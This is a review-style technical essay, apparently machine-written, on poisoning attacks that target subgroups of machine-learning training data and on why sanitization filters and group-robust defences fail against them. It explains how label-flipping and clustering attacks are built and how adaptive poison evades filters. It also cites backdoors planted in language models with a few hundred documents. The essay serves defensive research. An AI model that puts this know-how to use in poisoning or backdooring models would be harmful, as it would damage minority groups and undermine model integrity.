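# Defending learning systems against subgroup-targeted attacks: where robust training and group-aware auditing fall short

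## Subgroup-targeted poisoning and what a defence must do

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories: emails into spam and legitimate mail, photographs into cats and dogs, census records into high and low incomes. In machine learning nobody writes the sorting rules by hand. Developers collect training data, which pairs example inputs with the correct answers (labels), and an algorithm adjusts a model's parameters until the model's answers fit the labels. A loss function puts a number on each misfit. Standard training, also known as empirical risk minimization, picks the parameters θ with the lowest average loss over all n training points:

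$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Every training point has equal weight in the average loss. A group that supplies 1% of the points has 1% of the weight, so a model can perform badly on the group and still reach a low average loss. Equal weighting also gives anyone who can add points to the training set some influence over the trained model.

In data poisoning, an attacker abuses that influence by adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. Access to training data can now be very cheap, because developers gather so much of it from the open web. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, reports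 that Carlini and colleagues showed an adversary could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a web-scale set of captioned images, by buying expired domains that the data set still indexed. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the price at about $60. That share amounts to 40,000 images, which would probably do little if spread evenly across the data set. But if an attacker could aim them all at a subgroup with 40,000 members, they would match the clean examples one for one.

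### Between one input and every input

Poisoning attacks differ in how much of the model's behaviour they are meant to change. An availability attack degrades the model on all inputs. NIST points out that developers can usually detect this because the standard performance figures drop. A targeted attack changes the prediction on a few chosen inputs. A backdoor attack teaches the model to respond to a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. The model errs only on inputs that carry the trigger, so the attacker has to alter inputs at the time of use as well as the training data.

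*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that falls between targeted and availability attacks. The victim is a subgroup, or subpopulation, which can be people who share attributes, such as women over 60, or a cluster of similar inputs. The poisoned model fails on unmodified inputs from the subgroup and works almost as before on the rest.

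Their definition starts from a filter function F, which returns 1 for inputs that belong to the subgroup and 0 for all others. Write f for the model that training produces from the clean data alone, and g for the model that it produces from the clean data plus the attacker's points. The attack then has two measures:

$$\text{Target} = \Pr[\,g(x) \neq y \mid F(x)=1\,] - \Pr[\,f(x) \neq y \mid F(x)=1\,]$$

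$$\text{Collateral} = \Pr[\,g(x) \neq y \mid F(x)=0\,] - \Pr[\,f(x) \neq y \mid F(x)=0\,]$$

Each term is the probability that a model misclassifies an input x with correct label y, given whether the filter F selects x. Target damage is the rise in the error rate on the subgroup, and collateral damage is the rise on everyone else. A good attack causes high target damage and low collateral damage with few added points. It is a targeted attack if F selects a single input and an availability attack if F selects every input. The probabilities are taken over fresh data, so an attack succeeds only if the damage extends beyond a few memorized examples to members of the subgroup whom the attacker has never seen.

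For a subgroup that makes up a share π of the population, the overall error rate rises by π × Target + (1 − π) × Collateral. A small π therefore hides the attack. Take a test set of 10,000 cases, a subgroup that accounts for 1% of them, and a clean model with 90% accuracy. Suppose poisoning lowers the subgroup's accuracy by 50 points and doesn't affect anyone else. Fifty of the subgroup's 100 cases turn from right to wrong, and overall accuracy falls by 0.5 points, to 89.5%. The standard error of an accuracy near 90% on 10,000 cases is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000), or 0.3 points, so the fall is less than two standard errors. Detecting it is even harder in practice, because the defender rarely knows what the clean model would have scored.

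Accuracy on the subgroup's 100 members in the test set has a standard error of 3 to 5 points, so a 50-point drop is unmistakable. But it is hard to know which subgroup to check.

### How the attack works

Jagielski and colleagues assume a fairly weak attacker. The attacker can add training points but cannot remove or edit anyone else's, never sees the training set or the model's parameters, and cannot change inputs once the model is in use. The attacker does have a separate sample from the same distribution and enough computing power to train a comparable model, and knows the loss function and, in most of the experiments, the model's architecture.

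The attacker first chooses a subgroup to target. Attribute matching, which the paper calls FeatureMatch, selects everyone whose annotations have given values, such as one combination of education, race and gender. This suits an attacker who wants to harm a particular group, but it requires annotated data. Clustering, or ClusterMatch, works without annotations. The attacker trains a stand-in model on the separate sample, records the model's internal representation of each input, compresses these representations to a few dimensions, and groups them with a standard clustering algorithm (k-means, usually with 100 clusters). The model treats inputs in the same cluster as similar. This helps the attacker because a model that already separates a cluster from the others can learn something false about it without changing how it handles nearby clusters.

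In a label-flipping attack, the attacker then draws examples of the subgroup from the separate sample, gives them all the same wrong label, and adds them to the training set. The inputs are genuine, and only the labels are false. The poison ratio ρ is the number of poison points divided by the number of clean training points in the subgroup (Jagielski and colleagues write α for it). It is usually far larger than the corruption fraction, which is the share of the whole training set that the attacker controls.

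### How much damage it did

Jagielski and colleagues also tested their attacks against a few defences, but all the figures here come from undefended models. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the worst-hit cluster lost 74 percentage points of accuracy at a poison ratio of 1. That took about 144 poison points based on the subgroup sizes in the results, or 126 according to the paper's introduction, both under 0.6% of a training set of 25,000. On UCI Adult, a set of census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, one cluster lost 66.7 percentage points at a ratio of 2. The paper reports 48 poison points for this attack, but it also lists 48 as the subgroup's average size, which would mean a ratio of 2 takes about 96.

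These are the worst cases out of many clusters, selected after the damage was measured. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, or about a hundred per cluster, so the figure for each cluster is noisy and the maximum is biased upwards. The averages over the five worst-hit clusters are a safer guide. The table below covers clustering with label flipping and gives all damage in percentage points. For faces and reviews, a "small" network is one in which training adjusted only the last layer or layers.

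| Data and model | Clean accuracy | Worst cluster, ρ = 1 | Mean of worst five, ρ = 1 | Mean of worst five, ρ = 2 | Mean collateral, ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 80.3% | 34.8 | 32.7 | 48.0 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, large network | 86.3% | 73.8 | 61.6 | 62.7 | 1.3 |
| UTKFace (faces), small | 84.6% | 22.2 | 13.2 | 33.5 | 0.3 |
| UTKFace, large | 96.3% | 50.0 | 38.5 | 43.2 | 2.9 |
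| IMDB (film reviews), small | 88.9% | 4.9 | 2.9 | 6.1 | −0.3 |
| IMDB, large | 91.3% | 20.4 | 12.9 | 30.3 | 0.5 |
| UCI Adult, one small network | 83.7% | 37.5 | 34.3 | 36.7 | 1.4 |

The collateral column shows that these attacks are less stealthy than the worked example. On the small CIFAR-10 network, accuracy falls by 1.4 points on the other 99% of images and by 33 points on the attacked 1%, which lowers overall accuracy by about 1.7 points. The standard error there is 0.4. A defender with a trustworthy clean model for comparison would see the difference, but one who has only the poisoned model would see an accuracy of 78 or 79% and have no reason to find it odd.

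Clustering mostly did more damage than attribute matching. At a ratio of 2, the five worst-hit subgroups on UCI Adult lost 36.7 points on average with clustering and 19.5 with attribute matching; for the small face model, the figures were 33.5 and 19.2. In one exception, attribute matching at a ratio of 1 damaged an Adult subgroup by 46.7 points, more than any cluster lost at that ratio. The quality of the representation also matters. When Jagielski and colleagues clustered raw CIFAR-10 pixels, the five worst-hit subgroups lost 18.7 points, compared with 32.7 when they clustered the network's last layer.

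Attribute matching remains the more worrying method for anyone concerned with discrimination, because it lets the attacker choose which group to harm. Among Black women with a high-school education in the Adult data, accuracy fell from 91.4% to 76.7%. Attribute matching also worked on the face model, even though that model received only pixels, and accuracy for one group of Latino and Middle Eastern faces fell from 100% to 60%.

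When the attacker did not know the victim's architecture and built the clusters with a different network, damage to the five worst-hit CIFAR-10 clusters dropped from about 62 points to about 16, and adding more poison did not help. Keeping the architecture secret therefore weakens the attack considerably but does not stop it. Another experiment replaced plain label flipping with poison optimized using influence functions, which estimate how each training point shifts the model's predictions. On ten subgroups of the small face model, at a ratio of 1, this raised mean damage from 8.4 points to 38.6. Each attack took about 5.4 hours to compute, and the method was too slow to run on the large model. A gradient-based version that needed less computation did worse on the large model than label flipping. Label flipping therefore gives a lower bound on the damage an attacker can do to small models,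 and it was the best attack that Jagielski and colleagues had for large ones.

### Why some subgroups are easier to attack

These results vary widely between subgroups, and the 2020 experiments did not explain why. Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) investigated the cause in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, using linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight line or its higher-dimensional equivalent. They measured the difficulty of attacking a subgroup as the smallest number of poison points that made the model misclassify at least half of the subgroup, divided by the size of the whole clean training set. Their attack was stronger than label flipping. It starts from a target model that already misclassifies the subgroup and adds points that pull training towards that model.

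Across 1,430 synthetic data sets, a subgroup's vulnerability to poisoning depended first on how well a line could separate the classes. Where the classes overlapped heavily, nearly every subgroup was easy to attack. In one such data set, even the most resistant of the subgroups shown needed poison equal to only 3.5% of the training data. Where the classes were well separated, the amount needed varied much more between subgroups, from about 5% to almost 36% in a single data set.

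Rose and colleagues tested four possible predictors of how hard a subgroup is to attack. Difficulty did not correlate strongly with the subgroup's size, the clean model's accuracy on it or the clean model's loss on it. It did correlate strongly with the fourth predictor, which compares the clean model with the best model that gets at least half of the subgroup wrong and measures how much higher the second model's loss is on the clean data. If the difference is small, a model can misclassify the subgroup and still fit the rest of the data almost as well, so the attack is easy. The difference is often small for a subgroup at the edge of the data, since a slight tilt of the decision boundary cuts it off. A subgroup just as close to the boundary but surrounded by well-classified neighbours is hard to flip because the neighbours have to flip with it.

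The pattern held on UCI Adult, across 2,736 subgroups that needed at least one poison point. Some of the correlation probably comes from the method, because the target models that define the loss difference also guide the attack. Still, a group's description doesn't seem to reveal how vulnerable the group is. Two groups of women in clerical jobs, similar in size and both classified perfectly by the clean model, differed only in whether the relationship field read "Not In Family" or "Unmarried". The first needed poison equal to 7% of the training set and the second 2%, which on 15,682 records is roughly 1,100 points against 310. A defender also can't simply compute the loss difference and guard the weak groups, because the calculation needs clean data.

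### Larger models, and the size of the group

Experiments on linear models cannot show how model size changes the effect of an attack. In the 2020 results, the attacks did more damage to the larger networks on every data set where the comparison was possible, although those networks were more accurate before the attack. *Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) tests the effect of model size directly with 1,626 poisoning runs on UCI Adult, CivilComments (online comments, which the model labels toxic or not) and CelebA (photographs of celebrities, here with the person's gender as the label). It selects subgroups by attributes and flips the labels of existing training points, so a ratio of 2 here means that two-thirds of the subgroup's labels are false.

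At that ratio, target damage was 89% higher in the largest models than in the smallest on Adult, 45% higher on CivilComments and 22% higher on CelebA. The proposed explanation is memorization. A high-capacity model can fit a rare group separately from the rest of the data. In the extreme case, the model makes one decision per subgroup by following its majority label, so an attacker who supplies most of the subgroup's labels controls the decision. Jagielski and colleagues had already proved an impossibility theorem for such learners. Logistic regression is less flexible. In a two-dimensional illustration by Gupta and colleagues, an attack bent a larger network's boundary around the poisoned cluster but hardly moved the logistic regression's boundary.

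Model size affected the damage from poisoning most for medium-sized groups. On non-toxic comments that mention Buddhists, of which the training set had 314, the smallest language model lost 2 points of accuracy and a larger one lost 82. For the largest groups, accuracy fell about equally in models of all sizes. Accuracy on the smallest groups fell little, by an average of 4 points on CivilComments and 9 on CelebA, and Gupta and colleagues concluded that poisoning small attribute-defined groups looks infeasible.

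That conclusion is narrow because their attacker only flipped labels and only targeted subgroups defined by human-readable attributes, which are harder to poison. Jagielski and colleagues, who used clustering to define subgroups, lowered accuracy on a group of 29 faces by 50 points. The link between subgroup size and damage is also compatible with Rose and colleagues' finding of no such link, because the two studies measured the amount of poison differently. Gupta and colleagues fixed the ratio of poison to subgroup size, so a larger subgroup brought more poison into the training set, while Rose and colleagues measured poison relative to the whole data set.

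Larger training sets do not dilute backdoor attacks. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 documents were enough to plant a trigger in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest saw over twenty times as much clean data as the smallest. This result does not transfer directly to subgroups. Clean text contains no examples of the trigger, so nothing in it contradicts the poison, whereas a larger dataset usually includes more unpoisoned examples from the targeted subgroup. Additional clean data about that subgroup dilutes the attack, but additional data about other people may have no effect.

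### What to ask of a defence

A defence against these attacks should reduce the damage to the targeted subgroup, keep clean data from minority groups, and still work against an attacker who knows about the defence.

Evaluations must measure target damage on the attacked subgroup, because the attack hardly changes overall accuracy. They must also test many subgroups, because susceptibility varies so much that success on one or two is weak evidence that a defence will work on others. The filters that Jagielski and colleagues tried helped some subgroups and failed to protect others.

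Sparing clean minority data is hard because it often resembles poisoned data. Points with flipped labels in a small subgroup are few, unlike most of the data, and hard for the model to fit. Clean examples from a rare group often have the same three properties. A defence that discards or down-weights unusual points may remove the poison, but it may also remove the only examples from which the model could have learned to treat the group correctly. The defence can then harm the group as an attack would, even if no one has poisoned the data.

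The usual measure here is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any group in the test set. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, set up two benchmarks for it that later work still uses. For Waterbirds, they cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, with 95% of training waterbirds on water and 95% of training landbirds on land. A model can therefore learn to classify the background instead of the bird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. The other benchmark uses CelebA, with hair colour as the label. Most blond people in it are women, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.

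Standard training gave an average accuracy of 97.3% on Waterbirds but 60.0% on the worst group. On CelebA, the average was 94.8% and the worst group's accuracy was 41.1%. The models had fitted nearly every training image, including those of the rare groups, but failed to generalize from them. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) reports similar gaps, with an average of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 62.6% on Waterbirds, and 94.9% and 47.7% on CelebA.

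Nobody poisoned these data sets, so a good score on them is evidence about fairness to rare groups but not about security. They do show how exposed such groups are, since an attacker could match the 56 waterbirds on land one for one with poison amounting to 1.2% of the training set, and the blond men with 0.8%. Waterbirds already contains a small accidental version of such poison, because three landbird species are labelled "waterbird". When Jo and colleagues corrected the labels, the worst-group accuracy of group DRO, a method that trains for the group with the highest loss, rose from 90.6% to 94.1%.

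The remaining test is whether a defence withstands an adaptive poisoner, who knows which defence is in use and chooses the poison accordingly. If a filter discards points with high loss, for example, this attacker looks for damaging points with low loss. NIST counts such attacks among those with full knowledge of the system. It insists on them because researchers have repeatedly published defences that withstood weak attackers but failed against stronger ones. The examples come from evasion, where the attacker manipulates inputs instead of training data. In one evasion study, Tramèr and colleagues designed attacks around 13 published defences and got past them all.

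*Towards Fair Medical AI* (2025) tested debiasing against label poisoning, but not against an attacker who adapts to the debiasing. The experiment flipped lung-cancer labels for patients of one sex, in steps from none of them to all. With ordinary representations of the CT scans, a measure of unfairness between the sexes rose close to 1. With representations debiased to remove demographic information, it never exceeded 0.046. The flips were random within each sex and took no account of the debiasing. An attacker who knew that the representations no longer separated men from women could look for a cluster of patients that they still separated, and poison that cluster. A small gap between the sexes also doesn't show how much the attack harmed the targeted patients, since a model that had become equally bad for both sexes would have a small gap too.

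## Removing suspicious training points

The most direct defence against poisoning is to find the poisoned points and delete them. A sanitization filter scores every training point by how suspicious it looks and discards the points with the worst scores before training. It doesn't need to know which subgroup the attacker chose. It also takes little computation and usually reduces overall accuracy only slightly, which helps explain its popularity.

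Most of the evidence on subpopulation attacks comes from tests of five filters designed for other attacks. TRIM and SEVER are meant for availability attacks, activation clustering and spectral signatures for backdoors, and EPIc for attacks on single inputs.

### How each filter scores the data

TRIM filters training points by their loss. The defender estimates the number m of poison points among n training points and trains a model on all n. TRIM then keeps the n − m points with the lowest losses, retrains on those, and repeats until the kept set stops changing or TRIM reaches its limit on rounds. Each round ranks all n points again, so a dropped point can come back. The method relies on mislabelled points contradicting the rest of the data, so that a model that fits most of the data fits them badly.

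SEVER uses gradients. The gradient of a point's loss describes how strongly, and in which direction, that point pushes the model's parameters during training. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, reasoned that outliers can only move a model far if their gradients are large and point the same way. SEVER trains a model, computes the gradient gᵢ of each point's loss, subtracts the average gradient ḡ, and finds the direction v along which the centred gradients vary most. Each point's score is its squared extent in that direction:

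$$\tau_i = \big((g_i - \bar{g}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

SEVER then draws a random threshold between zero and the highest score, removes the points above it and retrains. It stops when the scores add up to less than a preset limit. In a 2018 test on the Enron spam data with 1% of the training set corrupted, the error rate was 7.4% with SEVER and between 13.4% and 20.5% with the competing filters, compared with 3% without corruption.

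SEVER also comes with a proven bound on the average loss over the population. The proof assumes that the gradients of the clean points have variance at most σ² in every direction, the loss is strongly convex with curvature ξ, the learner finds the exact minimum on whatever data it receives, and the sampling error meets a further condition. Then, with probability at least 9/10, the loss exceeds the best possible by at most Cασ²/ξ, where α is the corruption fraction and C is a constant. The number of parameters does not appear in the bound, which is unusual for such results.

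But the bound covers only the average. If the whole excess falls on a subgroup with population share π, and everyone else's loss stays the same, the subgroup's own loss can rise by 1/π times as much:

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\cdot\frac{C\alpha\sigma^2}{\xi} \approx \frac{C\rho\,\sigma^2}{\xi}$$

The approximation holds because α/π is roughly the poison ratio ρ. An attacker who adds one poisoned point for each point in a small subgroup has a tiny α but a ρ of 1. The theorem then guarantees a good model for the population but almost nothing for the subgroup, however large the training set.

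Spectral signatures apply the same formula to a network's internal representations instead of its gradients. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) proposed the method. The defender trains a network on all the data and takes its representation of every point with a given label. The defender then centres these representations, finds their main direction of variation, scores each point along it and removes the highest scorers. The number removed is 1.5 times the largest number of poison points the defender expects. After doing the same for every other label, the defender trains a new network from scratch. In the paper's tests on CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned images were enough to plant a backdoor that worked on about 90% of test images carrying the trigger. Filtering brought the error on such images to within 1% of a clean network's. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in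 Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts the method to models of program code.

Tran and colleagues also proved when the scores are reliable. If poison makes up a share q of the class, and neither the clean nor the poisoned representations have variance above σ² in any direction, it is enough that the two means μ satisfy

$$\lVert \mu_{\text{clean}} - \mu_{\text{poison}} \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{q}$$

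When 5% of the points are poisoned, the means of the poisoned and clean points must lie about 11 standard deviations apart. Backdoors can produce such a gap because every poisoned image carries the same trigger, which the network learns to amplify because it predicts the label so well. Genuine photographs with flipped labels have no trigger, so the network can use only the subgroup's natural features, which also occur in correctly labelled examples.

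Activation clustering, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2018, also works class by class. The defender trains a network, records the activations of its last hidden layer for every point with a given label, compresses them to a few dimensions and splits them into two clusters with k-means. If the class contains poison, one cluster should hold most of it. Attackers usually control few points, so the simplest version of the filter deletes the smaller cluster. However, k-means returns two clusters for any class, poisoned or not. In a clean class, the filter also deletes the smaller cluster, which may be a genuine minority, unless a further check on the clusters' size or separation clears it.

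In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) proposed EPIc, a defense that removes points during training. They studied attacks that subtly alter training images to change the prediction on one target image. In one such attack on a network trained from scratch, only 8% of the 500 poisoned images caused the change. Those images started as different photographs and came to resemble the target in different ways, so their gradients differed from one another and from those of the rest of their class.

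EPIc looks for this isolation. After a warm-up of 10 to 30 passes through the data, it computes how each point's loss changes with the input to the network's last layer. Within each class it picks medoids, actual data points that serve as cluster centres, until they make up 10 to 30% of the data. It assigns every point to the nearest medoid and drops each medoid that has no other point assigned to it. Training continues on the remaining data, and EPIc repeats the search every few passes. In the 2022 tests it cut the success rate of the attack just described from 45% to 1%, while overall accuracy fell from 95.0% to 90.3%. When Yang and colleagues instead dropped the highest-loss points, as TRIM does, they lost more clean data and failed to eliminate the harmful images.

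### When poison outnumbers the truth

TRIM's assumption that poison contradicts the rest of the data can fail inside a subgroup. Jagielski and colleagues illustrate this with a logistic regression model and three clusters of 20 clean points each. The attacker adds 30 falsely labelled points to one cluster, so that cluster has more false labels than true ones.

A simplified version of the arithmetic shows what goes wrong. Suppose the model can set its prediction for the attacked cluster independently of the other two, and gives all 50 points there the same probability p of having the false label. The cluster's total loss is

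$$-30\ln p - 20\ln(1-p)$$

which is lowest at p = 0.6. Each poison point then has a loss of −ln 0.6, or 0.51, and each clean point a loss of −ln 0.4, or 0.92. The defender correctly tells TRIM to remove 30 points. TRIM takes all 20 clean points in the cluster, because they have the highest losses, and then 10 of the poison points. Retraining on what is left pushes p towards 1, since the cluster now contains nothing but false labels. The clean points' losses grow, and they never get back in. Before the filter ran, the model leaned towards the false label at 60%. Afterwards it is nearly certain of it.

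With 10 poison points instead of 30, p would be one third, the poison would have the higher loss (1.10 against 0.41), and TRIM would remove exactly the poison points. In this simplified setting, whether TRIM works depends only on whether the poison ratio exceeds 1. Jagielski and colleagues saw the same failure with SEVER. Deep k-NN, another filter, flags a point if its label differs from the most common label among its nearest neighbours. It should fail in the same way, because it would flag clean points whose neighbours are mostly poison.

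Real models fall in between. They share parameters across subgroups, so correctly labelled examples from outside a subgroup can keep the prediction near the truth even where poison is in the majority. But if a very flexible model memorizes true and false labels alike, every loss approaches zero, and ranking points by loss does little to identify the poison.

### Tests on subpopulation attacks

Jagielski and colleagues ran TRIM and SEVER on the small face model, which predicts gender, and attacked clusters of similar faces with plain label flipping. The table shows target damage in percentage points for the worst-hit clusters at each poison ratio. These clusters may differ from one ratio to the next.

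| Poison ratio | Filter | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 | Cluster 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 16 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 13.0 |
| 0.5 | TRIM | 1 | 12 | 3 | −7 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | SEVER | −2 | 13 | 8 | −1 | 4.5 |
| 1 | none | 26 | 18 | 18 | 14 | 19.0 |
| 1 | TRIM | 16 | 18 | 15 | 6 | 13.8 |
| 1 | SEVER | 21 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 9.3 |
| 2 | none | 48 | 31 | 29 | 24 | 33.0 |
| 2 | TRIM | −2 | 6 | 19 | 26 | 12.3 |
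| 2 | SEVER | 17 | 17 | 18 | 18 | 17.5 |

The filters help on average. At a ratio of 2, TRIM removed nearly all the damage to the two worst-hit clusters, even though poison outnumbered clean data there two to one. The simplified arithmetic is therefore too pessimistic for this model. But TRIM did not reduce the damage to the fourth cluster at that ratio, or to the second cluster at the two lower ratios. The rise from 24 to 26 points is probably noise, since each cluster has only a few dozen faces in the test set and two points is about one face. A defender could not tell which clusters the filter had failed to protect.

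These tests also favoured the defence. Jagielski and colleagues gave both filters the exact number of poison points, which a real defender wouldn't know, and the attack was not designed to evade them. On film reviews at a ratio of 2, TRIM still didn't reduce the damage to the small language model and reduced it by only about 8% for the large one.

They tested the two backdoor filters on the single worst-hit cluster in each data set, using the small face model and the large review model:

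| Data and poison ratio | Filter | Poison found | Training data removed | Damage before | Damage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 1 | Activation clustering | 100% | 25.7% | 22.2 | 18.8 |
| Faces, 1 | Spectral signatures | 45.0% | 15% | 22.2 | 29.0 |
| Reviews, 2 | Activation clustering | 44.7% | 31.1% | 50.6 | 47.7 |
| Reviews, 2 | Spectral signatures | 13.3% | 15% | 50.6 | 51.7 |

The share of poison found means little unless we also know the share of data removed, because deleting 15% of the points at random would catch about 15% of the poison. On the film reviews, spectral signatures did slightly worse than random deletion.

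Activation clustering removed every poisoned image from the face dataset, but accuracy on the targeted subgroup still fell by 18.8 percentage points, nearly as much as without the defense. The filter deleted about 1,800 of roughly 7,000 training images to catch around 40 poisoned ones, so the remaining damage presumably came from the loss of clean data. Accuracy on everyone else fell by 3.8 points, compared with an average of 0.3 points in undefended attacks on this model.

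Few newer tests cover group-targeted poison, and the clearest one agrees with these results. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes an attack that injects bias into a language model by training it to refuse selected requests. The experiment fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned, and then discarded the half with the highest loss. This removed 48% of the poison, no better than chance. The paper conjectures that the model found the poisoned refusals easy to fit because it had already learned to refuse during safety training. If so, loss is a poor way to detect poison whenever the attack trains behaviour that the model already has.

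Filters have done badly on other recent attacks. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples, meant to make a language model leak its training data, with 5,040 harmless ones. Three anomaly detectors, run on the instructions, the responses or both, mostly found no poison. The best F1 score was 0.378, where 1 means a filter catches all the poison and flags nothing else.

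### What filters take from minorities

*Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Kaya and colleagues, 2025; first published in 2024) measured what share of each group's clean data EPIc removed during training on Waterbirds and CelebA. Across a backdoor attack, a subpopulation attack and a targeted attack, EPIc removed the rarest group (waterbirds on land in Waterbirds, blond men in CelebA) at about the same rate as the poison. By the time it had removed nearly all the poison, it had also removed most of the rarest group. It removed far fewer points from the common groups. Landbirds on water, which are uncommon but over three times as numerous as waterbirds on land, fell in between.

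To measure how these deletions affect accuracy, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues compared ordinary EPIc with a version that could not remove minority examples. On a 10% sample of CelebA with a backdoor attack, worst-group accuracy was 54.8% when minority examples were kept and 40.5% with ordinary EPIc. Overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 93.9% and 94.0% respectively. On Waterbirds with the subpopulation attack, the difference in worst-group accuracy was smaller (59.1% against 55.3%) and could be noise, since each setting had only three runs.

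The 14-point loss shrank as the sample grew, to 9.2 points on 20% of CelebA, 3.9 points on half and 2.3 points on the full data set. A filter should do most harm where a group has few examples to lose, and the 10% sample has only about 140 blond men. But most of the narrowing came from the version that spared the minority, whose worst-group accuracy fell from 54.8% to 45.9% as the data grew, and that is harder to explain. On the full data set, ordinary EPIc scored 43.6%, which is within the 41% to 47% range for standard training without a filter in the same paper, under a different attack. EPIc therefore seems to do serious harm to small minorities in small data sets, but the evidence of harm on the full CelebA is weak.

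In the same experiments, the attacked group on Waterbirds lost almost no accuracy under EPIc, but probably because the attack was weak rather than because EPIc stopped it. The attack mislabelled about 96 landbirds on land as waterbirds, in a training set with around 3,500 correctly labelled landbirds on land. That is a poison ratio of about 0.03, while Jagielski and colleagues used ratios of 0.5 to 2. When Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues ran this kind of attack on CelebA against standard training with no filter, the targeted group's accuracy dropped by at most 0.3%.

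The choice of poison helps explain why EPIc confused it with the minority. A landbird on land labelled "waterbird" has the same label and background as a genuine waterbird on land. Any attacker can create this resemblance by mislabelling examples from a common group so that they fall into a rare combination of label and background. Combining EPIc with a group-robust training method did not resolve the conflict either.

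Some filter developers now check for this side effect. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for data that combines media such as images and text, comes with a warning that unequal removal rates can change the make-up of the remaining data. Its evaluation reports how much clean data the filter removes, including from unpoisoned data sets. Breaking that figure down by subgroup would show a defender how much of a minority's clean data the filter removes even when there is no attack.

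### Attackers who know the filter

None of the failures on faces and film reviews required an attacker who adapts to the defence. The standard evidence on what adaptation adds is *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018). It presents three attacks designed to evade common anomaly detectors, including ones based on nearest neighbours, training loss and singular-value decomposition, the technique behind SEVER and spectral signatures. Even with these filters in place, adding poison equal to 3% of the training data raised test error from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam data and from 12% to 29% on IMDB reviews. Older attacks, which were not designed to evade the filters, failed against them.

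Koh and colleagues used linear models and measured overall error, so their figures don't apply directly to subgroups. A subgroup attacker probably has an easier task. To raise the overall error rate by 20 points, the poisoned points must influence the model heavily without standing out. Damaging one cluster can require poisoning less than 1% of the training data, and the poisoned points can use genuine, unaltered inputs.

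Later work has not reversed the finding. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes poison for language models that survived 11 defences applied to the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. It reports that filtering fails even when the defender knows exactly how the attacker made the poison. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) concludes that most defences applied during training remain largely ineffective against poison that looks statistically normal, though it bases this partly on the work of Koh and colleagues. Neither paper is about attacks on subgroups.

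Yang and colleagues support their claim that EPIc resists adaptive attackers mostly with argument rather than experiments. They assume the attacker knows the defence, but most of their tests used existing poisoned data sets from the developers of earlier attacks. They point out that an attacker would have to make harmful points whose gradients cluster together, because EPIc drops only isolated ones. For attacks that make tiny changes to images, they expect this to require a prohibitive amount of extra computation and make the attack weaker. They leave open whether choosing better starting images would help the attacker.

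Their argument is weaker for label flipping. If an attacker takes many similar inputs from one cluster and gives them all the same wrong label, their gradients are likely to be similar from the start, without compute-intensive optimization. It is not known whether EPIc would miss such poison, because the only subpopulation attack that Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested spread a little poison over a very large group. There seems to be no published test of any of these five filters against a subpopulation attack adapted to it.

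### What a trusted sample would have to contain

The filter in the three-cluster example deleted the wrong points because it could not determine which of two conflicting labels was true. A handful of checked examples from that cluster would have resolved the conflict. Several filters, including ASSET, by Pan and colleagues (2023), and a detector by Qi and colleagues (2023), therefore compare the training data with a small trusted sample that the defender has checked by hand. These filters use between 10 and 1,000 clean examples as a model of normal data and flag the training points that differ most from it.

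Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues doubt that this protects minorities. A trusted sample usually has the same composition as the training data, so it contains few or no members of rare groups, and clean minority examples will look as anomalous as poison. They did not test this hypothesis, but simple arithmetic supports it. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set. A random sample of 100 images has a 31% chance of containing none of them, and even a sample of 1,000 would contain only about 12.

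A sample balanced by subgroup might avoid the problem, but building one can require a lot of checking. Finding 20 waterbirds on land by random checking would mean inspecting about 1,700 images on average, more than a third of the training set. Checking 20 examples from each of 100 clusters would take 2,000 checks. Covering every combination of ten yes-or-no attributes would create 1,024 groups and require over 20,000 checked records, more than the entire Adult training set of 15,682 used in the experiments on subgroup vulnerability. The defender can save effort by covering only the groups that seem likely targets, but the attacker can then target a different group.

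*SAGE*, a 2026 paper on cleaning poisoned data, indirectly supports prioritizing the coverage of the checked examples over their number. Its filter uses a few dozen checked examples, some clean and some confirmed as poison. It trains a network on a separate data set to place similar images close together, then classifies each training image as clean or poisoned according to which checked examples it most resembles. On CIFAR-10, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in every test of attacks without a trigger, while discarding less than 2% of the training data. The spread of the clean examples across classes mattered more than their number. The same may well hold for subgroups within a class, though the experiments did not cover them.

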